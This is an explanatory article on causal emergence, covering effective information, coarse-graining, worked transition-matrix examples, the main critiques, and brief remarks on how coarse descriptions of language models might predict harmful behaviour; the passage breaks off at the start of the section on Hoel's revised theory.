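# Causal emergence and whether coarse-grained descriptions of networks predict better

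## What it means for a coarse description to predict better

Causal emergence is the claim that a high-level description of a system can carry stronger causal information than the full low-level description. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi gave the claim a mathematical form in 2013, and researchers have since looked for the effect in cellular automata, brain scans and gene networks. The claim seems odd at first because a description that leaves out details should be, at best, as good as one that includes them all, and much of the argument over causal emergence is about what "good" means here. The question now also matters to people who study AI systems. They can describe a language model by its billions of internal numbers or by a few broad traits, and they want to know which description better predicts harmful behaviour.

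### The thermostat and the room

The microscale is the most detailed description in use. For the air in a room, this could be a list of every particle's position and velocity. A macroscale is any description with fewer states or variables that can be worked out from the microscale, such as the air's temperature. The rule that leads from one to the other is called a coarse-graining, and it maps many microstates onto one macrostate. In *What is emergence, after all?*, Rizi (2025) gives temperature as essentially the mean kinetic energy per particle, with a relative fluctuation of one over the square root of the number of particles. The temperature of a hundred particles would therefore fluctuate by about a tenth, while the temperature of a roomful of air hardly fluctuates at all.

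"Micro" is a relative term. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) stress that the starting description need not be fundamental physics. One of their examples starts with 16 states, each a string of four binary digits, and maps eight to ON and the other eight to OFF.

Philosophers would say that the temperature supervenes on the particles, meaning that the state of all the particles determines the temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference", where A is the temperature and B is the particles. The temperature does not determine the state of the particles, since two rooms at 20°C almost certainly differ in where their particles are. This is multiple realisability, where one macrostate has many possible microstates. Philosophers of mind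 use the term more strictly. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, reserves it for cases where the underlying things differ in relevant ways, such as memory in a human hippocampus and in the mushroom bodies of a bee's brain, and reports that some philosophers now doubt how common such cases are. Causal emergence needs only the weaker fact that many microstates of a gas share one temperature, which nobody disputes.

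### Entropy, mutual information and do()

Researchers in this debate measure predictive strength in bits. The entropy of a variable is the average surprise in its value, H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result. Mutual information is the average drop in the entropy of Y when one learns X, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

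Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a light switch and a bulb. If the bulb always follows the switch, and the switch is up half the time, then knowing the switch removes the whole bit of doubt about the bulb. Now suppose that the wiring is loose:

| | bulb on | bulb off |
|---|---|---|
| switch up | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| switch down | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Knowing the switch's state still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. A transition matrix is the same kind of table for a whole system. Its rows are the system's possible states now, and its columns are its possible states a moment later.

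Mutual information between two observed variables doesn't show that one affects the other. If a hall lamp and a porch lamp run off the same timer, an observer who sees one lit knows that the other is lit too. If the lamps are on half the time, their states share one bit of mutual information. But unscrewing the hall bulb doesn't change the porch lamp. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for an intervention that sets a variable to the value x from outside, regardless of what would normally set it. The porch lamp behaves the same under do(hall = on) and do(hall = off), so the mutual information between the intervention and the porch lamp's state is zero.

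Observation can also make a real cause look weak. If a working light switch stays up 99% of the time, the observed mutual information between switch and bulb is only 0.08 bits, because the switch's position varies so little. Setting the switch up and down equally often raises the mutual information to 1 bit. This changes the input distribution, meaning how often each starting state occurs, but not the wiring.

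Setting a room to 20°C also puts its particles in some particular arrangement, so interventions on a macrostate need one more convention. Hoel defines a coarse-grained intervention as the equally weighted average of the micro interventions that match the macrostate.

### Why the macroscale should not be able to win

A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let X be the microstate now and Y the microstate a moment later, and coarse-grain both, to f(X) and g(Y). Then, for any one input distribution,

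I(f(X); g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y).

In an example from Hoel's paper, the two sides of the inequality are equal. A system has eight states. From any of the first seven, it jumps to one of those seven at random, each with probability 1/7, and the eighth state always leads back to itself. If the system starts in each state equally often, the next state has 3 bits of entropy. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty in seven cases out of eight and none in the other, so the mutual information is 3 − (7/8)(2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits. Lumping the first seven states together gives a two-state system that never changes state. With the same starting frequencies, now 7/8 and 1/8, its mutual information is also 0.54 bits. The coarse description leaves out the differences among the first seven states without losing or gaining any information about the future.

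A careless grouping does much worse. If states 1, 2, 3 and 8 form one group and the other four form another, the figure drops to about 0.015 bits. Most groupings are careless, and the number of possible groupings grows quickly. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) counts 15 ways to partition four states and 4,140 ways to partition eight.

If the macroscale can at best match the microscale, the claim that it can predict better is puzzling. Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, accept the inequality and describe the reductionist position that seems to follow from it. On this position, which they call a null hypothesis, macroscale descriptions are useful only because our computing power is limited, and the microscale already contains all the information. Any real gain must therefore come from a comparison that the inequality does not cover. The inequality holds for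 any one input distribution, so it does not cover comparisons between a microscale under one set of interventions and a macroscale under another. Effective information, the measure behind the original claim, involves such a comparison because it sets every state equally often at whichever scale is being measured. Another way to find a gain is to count only a particular kind of information instead of the total.

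### Three things "better" can mean

People on both sides of this debate say that a macroscale is better, but they may be referring to its causal strength, self-containment or economy.

**Causal strength** is how tightly a cause and its effect go together when someone intervenes. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) grants that one could in theory predict the thermostat's reading from the particles, but argues that "prediction is not the same thing as causation". The room's temperature is a better answer to what caused a reading of 20°C than the exact arrangement of particles, because countless other arrangements would have given the same reading, while a different temperature would have changed it.

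Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* reports another of Hoel's examples, with two groups of ten neurons. When six neurons in group A fire, about six in group B fire next, but which six is close to random. The link between individual neurons is therefore very weak, while the link between the number firing in each group is reliable. The example illustrates causal strength fairly well, but it doesn't show that the coarse description forecasts better, because anyone who knows which neurons in group A fired can also count them. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related complaint to the magazine about one of Hoel's essays, in which he found little that "the world's most orthodox reductionist would disagree with", since reductionists also use higher levels to make predictions. Hoel replied that his claim is stronger, and that higher scales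 provably have more causal influence than the scales below them.

**Self-containment**, technically called closure, means that a macro process runs by its own rules, so someone who knows its present state does not need the micro detail to predict what it does next. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compare it to a computer running the command c = a + b, where the value of c depends on a and b and not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They add that closure matters in practice because some interventions are far easier than others. Almost nobody can change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water, but anyone can warm the glass. If the macro process is self-contained, warming the glass is enough to control what happens at the macro level.

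A macroscale can be self-contained, meaning that it predicts its own next state without microscale detail, and still have no more causal strength than the microscale. Suppose each of eight states leads back to itself with certainty, and the states are grouped into two sets of four. The two-state description is valid and self-contained, but its causal relations are no stronger than those of the microscale, where each cause already determines its effect and each effect has only one cause. Hoel uses a similar system to argue that this closure only identifies which compressions are accurate. *Causal Emergence 2.0* therefore also requires a gain in some measure of causation.

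**Economy** is the meaning that reductionists accept most readily. Data and computing power are limited, and a coarse model may forecast better because it needs less of both. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, treat this as an optimisation problem in which the best macrostate balances accurate prediction of some quantity of interest against the measurement and computation required. The choice of quantity matters because a model that gets each bird in a flock wrong can still get the flock's centre of mass right, and that may be all the researcher wants. This argument for coarse models depends on counting the measurement and computation. *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016) observes that, in the same framework, the best compression would be no compression if only accuracy counted.

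A coarse model has fewer parameters to estimate. An 8-state transition matrix has 64 entries, but each row must add up to 1, so the last entry in a row follows from the other seven, leaving 8 × 7 = 56 numbers to estimate. A 2-state matrix leaves only 2 × 1 = 2. Suppose an experimenter records 100 transitions, spread evenly over the starting states. In the 8-state model, only 12 or 13 transitions start from each state, and the typical error on a true probability of 1/7, or 0.14, is about 0.10. In the 2-state model, 50 transitions start from each state, and the typical error is never more than about 0.07. The 2-state model does not predict which of the original eight states comes next, but it may well predict which of the two groups comes next better than the 8-state model does, even though it contains no information that the larger model lacks.

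Daniels and Nemenman (2014), in *Automated adaptive inference of coarse-grained dynamical models in systems biology*, tested coarse models on a system whose true equations were known. They simulated an immune receptor with five sites that can each switch between two chemical states, which takes 32 coupled equations and 52 parameters, and added noise of about 10% to the measurements. Then they fitted several models to the data and tested their predictions on new cases. The full 52-parameter model, which used the same equations that had produced the data, predicted worst over the whole range they tried. Below 100 data points, a simple model with 5 parameters did best. Above that, it stopped improving, and a model whose complexity could grow with the data did better. Daniels and Nemenman expect the true model to predict best given enough measurements, so the coarse models' advantage depends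 on the amount of data being limited.

Limited computing power has a similar effect even when the rules are fully known. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power would run the rules, but one with less does better to learn the shapes that appear, such as gliders that crawl across the grid, and predict how they move and collide. Finzi and colleagues argue that standard information theory misses this because it assumes an observer who can compute anything.

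### Micro and macro in a neural network

A neural network is a large calculation made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. Training sets the weights, which normally stay the same while the network is in use, but the activations change with the input. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and it writes by predicting one piece after another.

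Developers can observe the whole microscale of a neural network, reading every weight and recording every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. The models are still hard to understand, and Rosas and colleagues cite deep learning as their example of a system where a complete description of the parts may not show where the emergent behaviour is. Researchers have therefore tried coarser variables, and three kinds matter most for AI safety. A representation-level variable is a quantity read from the activations that stands for a concept or trait. The simplest is a direction, a list of fixed numbers v₁, v₂, …, one for each activation a₁, a₂, … in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results gives a single score for the layer, Σ vᵢaᵢ. A persona is a character that the model can simulate, with traits that shape what it says and does. A disposition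 is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as flattering users, and researchers infer it from behaviour without examining the network's internals.

Directions and dispositions are coarse descriptions of different things. A direction summarises the activations on one input at one moment, while a disposition summarises what the weights do over a range of inputs. The value of a disposition therefore depends on which inputs the tester chose. A variable of one kind may not be good at predicting what the other kind predicts.

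Someone who wants to foresee a model's harmful behaviour can get a perfect microscale forecast by running the model, but only for one prompt at a time, and only for prompts somebody has thought of. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, a developer who tests ten thousand typical conversations before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it. To do better, the developer needs a quantity that can be measured in those ten thousand conversations and is still informative about the rest.

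The best quantity may depend on what it will be used for. A developer who hopes to remove a bad behaviour by changing a variable needs one that strongly affects that behaviour. An outside auditor with no access to the weights needs a description that works without them. For a team with only a few hundred test results, the most important requirement is that the description can be estimated from little data. A direction inside the network could meet that requirement and predict harmful answers well, even if changing it has no effect on those answers.

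## Effective information and the basic calculation of causal emergence

Effective information (EI) uses a separate input distribution for each scale, so the data-processing inequality does not prevent a description with fewer states from having higher EI. Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced the measure in 2003, in research on consciousness, to measure how strongly one part of a system, such as a group of neurons, can affect another. Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* replaces the outputs of part A with random noise, making all patterns equally likely, and computes the mutual information between A and the response of part B. Part B cannot influence the noise, so any information the two share must come from A's effect on B.

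In 2013, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi applied the idea to a whole system and its next state. Their paper is the first chapter of Hoel's thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016). Hoel then reworked the theory in *When the map is better than the territory*.

### From a transition matrix to a number

Take a system with n states. An experimenter sets it to each state with probability 1/n and records what comes next. The average of all the rows of the transition matrix gives the overall probability of each successor. Then

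EI = H(average row) − average H(row).

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know which state the experimenter chose. The second is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who does know. The loose light switch described earlier has an EI of 0.53 bits, and the working one has an EI of 1 bit.

One can also build the same number up state by state:

EI = (1/n) Σ D(row i ‖ average row), where D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q).

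D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. If a state's row is identical to the average row, setting the system to that state makes no difference to what happens next, and the state adds nothing to EI.

Two things can make EI low. A state may have many possible successors, or many states may share a successor. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, give a formula for each:

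determinism = 1 − average H(row) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(average row) / log₂ n

Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by log₂ n gives back EI:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Hoel calls the difference in brackets the effectiveness. It runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 only if every state has exactly one successor and shares it with no other state. Some four-state systems show how the parts combine:

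| What the states do | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to a different state | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two jump at random among the first three states; the other two lead to the fourth | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Each leads to all four with equal probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All lead to the same state | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last system is perfectly predictable and still has no EI, because nothing an experimenter does to it changes the outcome.

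Because of the factor log₂ n, a system with more states has a higher EI than an equally effective system with fewer. Hoel compares a light switch with a dial that has 256 positions and sets a bulb to 256 levels of brightness. Both are perfectly reliable, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial has 8. A macroscale always has fewer states than its microscale, so it can have a higher EI only if its effectiveness is high enough to offset the smaller log₂ n.

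Hoel defends the equal frequencies by comparing them to a randomised trial, where the experimenter assigns treatments without regard to how common they are outside the trial. Comolatti and Hoel add that a system's natural frequencies can completely hide its causal structure, since a system that has settled into one state shows no variation. Critics such as Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, object that frequencies that are equal at one scale are usually unequal at another.

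### The eight-state chain in full

In the eight-state chain from the previous section, seven states jump at random among themselves and the eighth stays put. If the experimenter sets all eight equally often, each of the first seven states comes next with probability 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/8, and the eighth also comes next with probability 1/8. The average row of the transition matrix is therefore uniform, so degeneracy is zero and noise alone keeps EI low.

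Setting the system to one of the first seven states rules out only one of the eight possible successors, which is worth log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.19 bits. Setting it to the eighth state rules out seven of them, which is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Therefore

EI(micro) = (7/8) log₂(8/7) + (1/8) log₂ 8 ≈ 0.17 + 0.375 ≈ 0.54 bits.

Hoel prints 0.55. The eighth state supplies more than two thirds of the total, although the experimenter chooses it only one time in eight.

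Now group the first seven states into one macrostate, A, and call the eighth B. An intervention on a macrostate s with k microstates is, as before, the equally weighted average of the micro interventions:

do(macrostate s) = (1/k) Σ do(microstate i), summed over the microstates in s.

The experimenter also sets each macrostate equally often. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, a paper from 2026, still uses this two-part rule. For the chain, it puts half of all interventions on the eighth state and spreads the other half over the first seven, which get 1/14 each. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B:

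| | A next | B next |
|---|---|---|
| A now | 1 | 0 |
| B now | 0 | 1 |

At the macro scale, determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0 and EI is 1 bit, so the chain shows causal emergence of about 0.46 bits. With the micro frequencies, EI is 0.54 bits at both scales, so the entire gain comes from the change in frequencies. The macro experimenter chooses the one state with a distinctive effect half the time instead of one time in eight.

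The gap widens as the chain grows. Let n − 1 states jump at random among themselves while the last one stays put. The micro value is then

EI(micro) = ((n−1)/n) log₂(n/(n−1)) + (1/n) log₂ n,

which is also the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in n. It falls to 0.34 bits for 16 states, 0.12 for 64 and about 0.01 for 1,024. The first term shrinks because ruling out one successor among n tells an observer less and less. In the second term, the last state's effect is worth log₂ n bits, but the experimenter chooses that state only one time in n, and n grows much faster than its logarithm. The two-state description stays at 1 bit throughout. With m macrostates, the gain can never exceed log₂ m, and in this family of chains it approaches that limit.

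Grouping can raise EI even when the grouped states have different transition probabilities. In a variant of the chain, Hoel gives each of the seven noisy states its own uneven set of probabilities, though none of them leads to the eighth state. The micro EI rises to 0.81 bits because the noisy states now differ somewhat in their effects, but the same grouping still has a higher EI of 1 bit.

### A gain without any noise

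A system with no randomness can show causal emergence too. An AND gate switches on only if both its inputs were on a moment earlier. Hoel and colleagues linked six of these gates in a ring of three pairs, with both gates in each pair taking their inputs from the previous pair. The ring has 64 states, and each has exactly one successor, so determinism is 1.

Its degeneracy is high, though, because many different states lead to the same next state. A pair has four possible states (both off, only the first on, only the second on, both on), and only the last of them switches on the next pair. If all initial states are equally likely, each pair will next be fully on with probability 1/4 and fully off with probability 3/4, which gives it an entropy of 0.81 bits. The three pairs together have an entropy of 2.43 bits, out of a possible 6. Of the network's 64 states, 27 lead to the state in which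 every gate is off.

At the macroscale, a pair is ON if both its gates are on, and OFF otherwise. Each pair copies the pair before it. The ring has eight macrostates, each with a different successor, so its EI is 3 bits.

This gain comes from inferring causes from effects. Someone who finds every gate off can't tell which of 27 microstates came before, but can say for certain which macrostate did. The macroscale doesn't improve forecasting, because anyone who knows the state of the six gates can already predict the next state with certainty.

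Hoel and colleagues split the change in EI into a gain in effectiveness and a loss in size:

change from effectiveness = (eff_macro − eff_micro) × log₂ n_macro

change from size = eff_micro × (log₂ n_macro − log₂ n_micro)

The ring's effectiveness rises from 0.41 to 1, which adds 1.79 bits, but having fewer states subtracts 1.22 bits, for a net gain of 0.57 bits. The eight-state chain gains 0.82 bits from higher effectiveness and loses 0.36 bits from having fewer states.

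They tried the calculation on several other small systems. One has four AND gates that sometimes misfire, grouped into two pairs, and 91% of its gain in effectiveness comes from averaging out noise. Another has two elements that respond to a burst of two spikes with a burst of their own. Its EI is only 0.16 bits over one time step, because one step cuts each burst in half. A third has nine neuron-like elements in three groups, and its macroscale describes each group as inhibited, receptive or bursting over two time steps. They also included a counterexample, a circuit of nine reliable logic gates that together compute "one or the other but not both". Describing this circuit as a single large gate loses most of its EI.

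| System | Micro EI (bits) | Macro EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four noisy AND gates | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| Six AND gates in a ring | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| Two bursting elements, over two time steps | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| Nine neuron-like elements | 0.59 | 3.51 |
| Nine-gate logic circuit | 7.43 | 2.00 |

The formula also shows when emergence is impossible. If the microscale's effectiveness is already 1, a macroscale has fewer states and cannot be more effective. If every state in fundamental physics turned out to have one cause and one effect, no macroscale could have more effective information. Hoel regards whether physics is like this as an open question and argues that it would matter less in practice, because real systems are open to outside noise and experimenters rarely work at the fundamental level.

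The 2013 paper also draws a philosophical conclusion from these numbers. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had argued that if the microscale already accounts for everything that happens, a macro cause would be a redundant second cause of the same event. Hoel and colleagues agree that only one scale can be causal, but they argue that it is the scale with the highest EI. In the ring of AND gates, that is the scale of pairs, not individual gates. This conclusion depends on the extra premise that causation happens at the scale with the highest EI. Someone who sees EI as a measure of how informative a description is can accept the 3-bit result and still reject that premise.

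### Channel capacity and codes

Hoel's explanation for the gain comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy channel has a fixed table of probabilities that says which output follows each input. The table does not settle how much information gets through, because this also depends on how often the sender uses each input. Shannon defined the channel's capacity as the largest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies can achieve:

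C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y).

A transition matrix has the same form as a channel's table, with interventions as inputs and effects as outputs. Hoel's example has four states. From any of the first three, the system moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth it stays put. A sender who treats each state as a separate symbol tries to send 2 bits per step, but 1.19 bits are lost to noise and only 0.81 get through. If the sender instead uses any of the first three states to mean 0 and the fourth to mean 1, the code carries only 1 bit per step but loses none of it. A 12-bit message then takes twelve steps instead of six and arrives without errors.

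Hoel argues that a macroscale is a code of this kind because it drops some distinctions between states and makes the remaining ones reliable. He defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any available model of the system can reach.

The comparison also puts a ceiling on causal emergence. Let X be the microstate when an experimenter makes the macro interventions, and Y the microstate that follows. By the data-processing inequality, the macro description cannot contain more information than the micro description under those same interventions, and no set of interventions can beat the channel's capacity. So

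EI(macro) ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ C,

and the gain can be at most C − EI(micro). Both the four-state and the eight-state chains have a capacity of 1 bit, and their two-state descriptions reach it.

The capacity is a property of the micro matrix, so an experimenter who works entirely at the microscale could get the full 1 bit from the eight-state chain by choosing the eighth state half the time. The macroscale yields more information than a microscale whose states all have equal weight, but not more than every possible weighting of the microscale.

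Equal weights are already the best choice for any system whose matrix has rows that are reorderings of one another and columns that all have the same sum. Such a system cannot show causal emergence, however noisy it is. The eight-state chain meets the column condition but not the row condition, because its last row has a single 1 while each of the others has seven entries of 1/7.

Coarse-graining is only one way to change the frequencies. Hoel also counts a model as a macroscale if it leaves some states out. In another of his eight-state systems, six states lead to any of the eight at random and two always stay as they are. The full model has an EI of 0.63 bits, while a model of just the two stable states has 1 bit. In a system of eight elements, the best EI moved steadily closer to the channel's capacity as he allowed more kinds of modelling choice, such as grouping elements, hiding them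 or fixing their starting values. This result supports the coding analogy, but allowing more choices also makes a high EI easier to get. The two-state model, for example, scores well because it leaves out the six states that are hard to predict.

### Searching for the best macroscale

In principle, one can search by listing every permitted grouping, computing the transition matrix and EI of each, and keeping the grouping with the highest EI. If that grouping is the microscale itself, the system shows no causal emergence.

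The 2013 paper restricts how states can be grouped. When two elements form a macro element, its state cannot depend on which of the two is in which state. The states of a pair of gates can be grouped into "both on" and "anything else", but not into "first gate on" and "first gate off", because that would keep a micro detail, which gate is on, in the macroscale.

These limits greatly shorten the search. Four on/off elements have 16 states, which can be partitioned in more than 10 billion ways. With the limits, Hoel and colleagues count 180 EI calculations for four elements, up from 27 for three and 5 for two. Even so, they could not exhaustively search the system of nine neuron-like elements, which has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, states over two time steps and whose full transition matrix would have almost 70 billion entries. They assumed that their grouping was the best one because similar groupings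 had been best in smaller systems, so 3.51 bits may not be the maximum.

Larger systems need shortcuts, and Griebenow, Klein and Hoel (2019), in *Finding the right scale of a network*, compared three of them on simulated networks, where each node is a state and the transition matrix describes a random walk along the links. A greedy search merges two nearby nodes, keeps the merger if EI rises, and moves on to the next pair. Gradient descent starts with each node belonging partly to several groups and gradually adjusts these memberships until each node belongs to only one. The spectral method uses the eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which are patterns over the nodes that one step of the walk only rescales. It discards the patterns that a step wipes out, since these correspond to degeneracy, and then clusters nodes with similar values in the remaining patterns.

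The spectral method was several orders of magnitude faster than the others on networks of 150 nodes, and it found about as much causal emergence as the greedy search. Gradient descent did worse in the harder cases. Networks whose best scale was intermediate took the longest, while those best left alone or almost completely merged were easy. None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best grouping. Later work, such as *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022), trains a neural network to find the macroscale.

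A high EI doesn't guarantee that a macroscale describes the system accurately. Suppose a macrostate contains two microstates, one that leads to ON and one that leads to OFF. The uniform average gives each outcome a probability of one half. If the system spends nearly all its time in the first microstate, this average understates the chance of ON. Griebenow and colleagues therefore weighted the nodes in a group by how often the walker visits them in the long run, rather than equally. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes two separate requirements for a usable coarse-graining: the macro rules must reproduce the coarse-grained behaviour of the microscale, and a macrostate must be a good enough stand-in for the microstates it summarises.

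EI depends on the choice of grouping. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* accepts the highest EI as an objective rule for choosing, but notes that the rule works only if a single grouping has the highest EI. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, now considers the search for a single best scale a shortcoming of the original theory, since a brain or a computer seems to work at several scales at once.

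## Objections to effective information and the revised theory of 2025

The best-known objection to causal emergence is that EI gives all states equal frequency at each scale. In a 2017 blog post, Aaronson called the effect a "normalization issue". He argued that a fair comparison must derive the macro frequencies from the micro ones, so that each macrostate occurs as often as all its microstates together. The macroscale could then never score higher than the microscale, because of the data-processing inequality.

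### Where the extra half bit comes from

The macro experimenter who gets 1 bit from the eight-state chain, instead of 0.54, chooses the eighth state half the time and each of the others 1/14 of the time. Suppose another experimenter uses these same frequencies but keeps track of all eight states. The eighth state then comes next with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/14, so

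H(next state) = (1/2) log₂ 2 + (1/2) log₂ 14 ≈ 2.40 bits.

Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty half the time and none the rest, which averages 1.40 bits. The difference is exactly 1 bit, so the eight-state description is just as informative as the two-state one.

| Frequencies used | Eight-state description | Two-state description |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight states 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
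| Each of the two macrostates 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Grouping the states adds no information in either row. In the comments under Aaronson's post, Hoel agreed that using the macro frequencies would also give 1 bit at the microscale.

Aaronson put the objection most sharply in a later comment. The microscale does at least as well as the macroscale whether one uses the frequencies with which a system naturally visits its states or lets an experimenter pick the most informative frequencies. He called EI an "unholy hybrid" because it lets the experimenter control the macrostates but requires equal frequencies for the microstates.

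Hoel's fullest reply is in *a primer on causal emergence*. He argues that if macro frequencies had to come from micro ones, nobody could measure the link between a light switch and a bulb without counting the atomic arrangements that make up "up" and "down". Suppose "up" had seven times as many arrangements as "down". The experimenter would then have to set the switch to "up" in seven of every eight trials, which nobody does, and a perfectly reliable switch would score 0.54 bits instead of 1. Hoel also objects to using the macro frequencies at the microscale, because doing so already relies on the macro grouping.

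The switch example is a good reason to use equal frequencies at the macroscale, but it doesn't show that the microscale lacks any information. Hoel himself thinks a stronger criticism would be that nobody has proved EI is the uniquely correct measure of causation, so a better measure might not show the effect.

The gain also depends on how finely someone divides the microstates. A commenter on Aaronson's post imagined adding a cup of tea and a jug of milk to a system, mixed so that every macrostate ends up with the same number of microstates, though the drinks influence nothing else. The same kind of change works on the eight-state chain if seven states that jump at random among themselves replace the eighth. Each of the two groups of seven still always leads to itself, but the micro EI is now 1 bit and the causal emergence has vanished.

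### Merging states with different effects

EI also treats the microstates inside each macrostate as equally frequent, and Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object to this in *Causal Emergence*. They borrow an example about cholesterol from the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol consists of HDL and LDL. If one protects against heart disease and the other promotes it, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on the mix, so "raise total cholesterol" is an ambiguous instruction. Hoel's rule for macro interventions would resolve the ambiguity by assuming half of each, whatever mix a real treatment produces. Under the same rule, setting a room to 80°F would mean averaging equally over every arrangement of particles with that temperature, including strange ones in which a few particles have nearly all the energy.

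Investigators often know something about which microstate an intervention will produce, so the average can't always be defended as representing their ignorance. Eberhardt and Lee point out that investigators with such knowledge could reasonably choose other weights, and then there would no longer be a single emergent macroscale.

They searched numerically for small systems where EI merges states that behave quite differently. One of them has these transition probabilities:

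| | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| from state 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| from state 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

State 2 is five times as likely as state 1 to lead to state 2. Merging states 1 and 2 still raises effective information (EI) from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so by Hoel's rule the two-state description is the right one. The gain is tiny, and the example shows only that EI permits merging states that behave this differently.

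Eberhardt and Lee then change the first row to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and EI becomes slightly higher without the merger (0.761 bits) than with it (0.758 bits). This is odd, because the merger is now harmless. States 1 and 2 both lead to state 3 with probability 0.1, so merging them doesn't affect a forecast of whether state 3 comes next. In the original system the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, and the merged description replaces both with 0.15, which is wrong for either state. EI is therefore higher with the merger only in the original system, where merging distorts the forecast.

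Their other main example is about time. One can choose the best grouping for one time step and then run the macro description for two steps, or work out the two-step probabilities first and then choose the grouping. Eberhardt and Lee think that the order shouldn't matter, but with EI it usually does. Their system has these probabilities:

| | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
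| from state 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| from state 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| from state 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Over one step, merging states 1 and 2 raises EI from 0.283 to 0.311 bits. Running the merged description for a second step gives an EI of 0.0488 bits. But when the two-step probabilities are computed before any merging, the full three-state description has an EI of 0.0524 bits, and EI is highest with all three states separate. A scientist using EI would therefore find a macroscale when measuring this system every second but not when measuring it every two seconds.

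States 1 and 2 are equally likely to lead to state 3, with probability 0.5 over one step and 0.25 over two. The merged two-state model therefore stays exact, even though its EI ranking against the unmerged model changes.

Eberhardt and Lee also distinguish potential from actual emergence. A system may never use its causes fully, just as a sender may not reach a channel's capacity. EI describes what those causes could achieve under ideal inputs. Whether a brain or an economy ever receives such inputs is an empirical question. Eberhardt and Lee prefer to group causes by the similarity of their effects, using only the transition probabilities and no input distribution. They would also allow causes and effects to be grouped differently. A goalkeeper who only needs to know whether a penalty will go left or right can use a coarse description of the kick, but needs a fine one to predict exactly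 where the ball will land.

### A better description or a new causal power

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that even if a macroscale scored higher on a measure everyone accepted, the emergence would be only epistemic. It would concern what we can explain and predict, and would not add any causal power to the world. EI belongs to a tradition that understands causes through interventions, and Dewhurst sees this tradition as an account of good causal explanation more than of what causation ultimately is.

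He adds that every macro intervention is also a micro intervention. For example, warming a room requires moving its particles. If the warming produced extra causal power at the macroscale, the particles would have to show a matching change, since they underwent the same intervention. Redescribing the eight-state chain as a two-state chain does not change the chain itself.

Dewhurst still considers the macroscale more than a convenience. He compares it to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a real pattern, a regularity that supports predictions and takes less information to record than a complete list of the details. Whether such a pattern exists is an objective matter, and Dewhurst values EI's potential to help find such patterns. He also allows that the macroscale might have causal powers in a modest sense if causation is nothing more than these informational relationships.

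The disagreement with Hoel is narrower than it may seem, since he also holds that the microscale determines everything about the macroscale and that his theory is consistent with physics. In the 2013 argument against Kim, Hoel attributed all causation to the scale with the highest EI, which is harder to defend. Aaronson found the idea of a single true scale absurd. One could truthfully explain why a dropped rock falls by citing the open hand, the nearby Earth or the curvature of spacetime, and the best answer depends on who is asking.

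### Causal emergence 2.0

Hoel released a revised theory, causal emergence 2.0, as a preprint in April 2025, and the journal *Patterns* published it in January 2026. It replaces EI with two simpler quantities. For a cause c and an effect e,

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | some other cause, not c).

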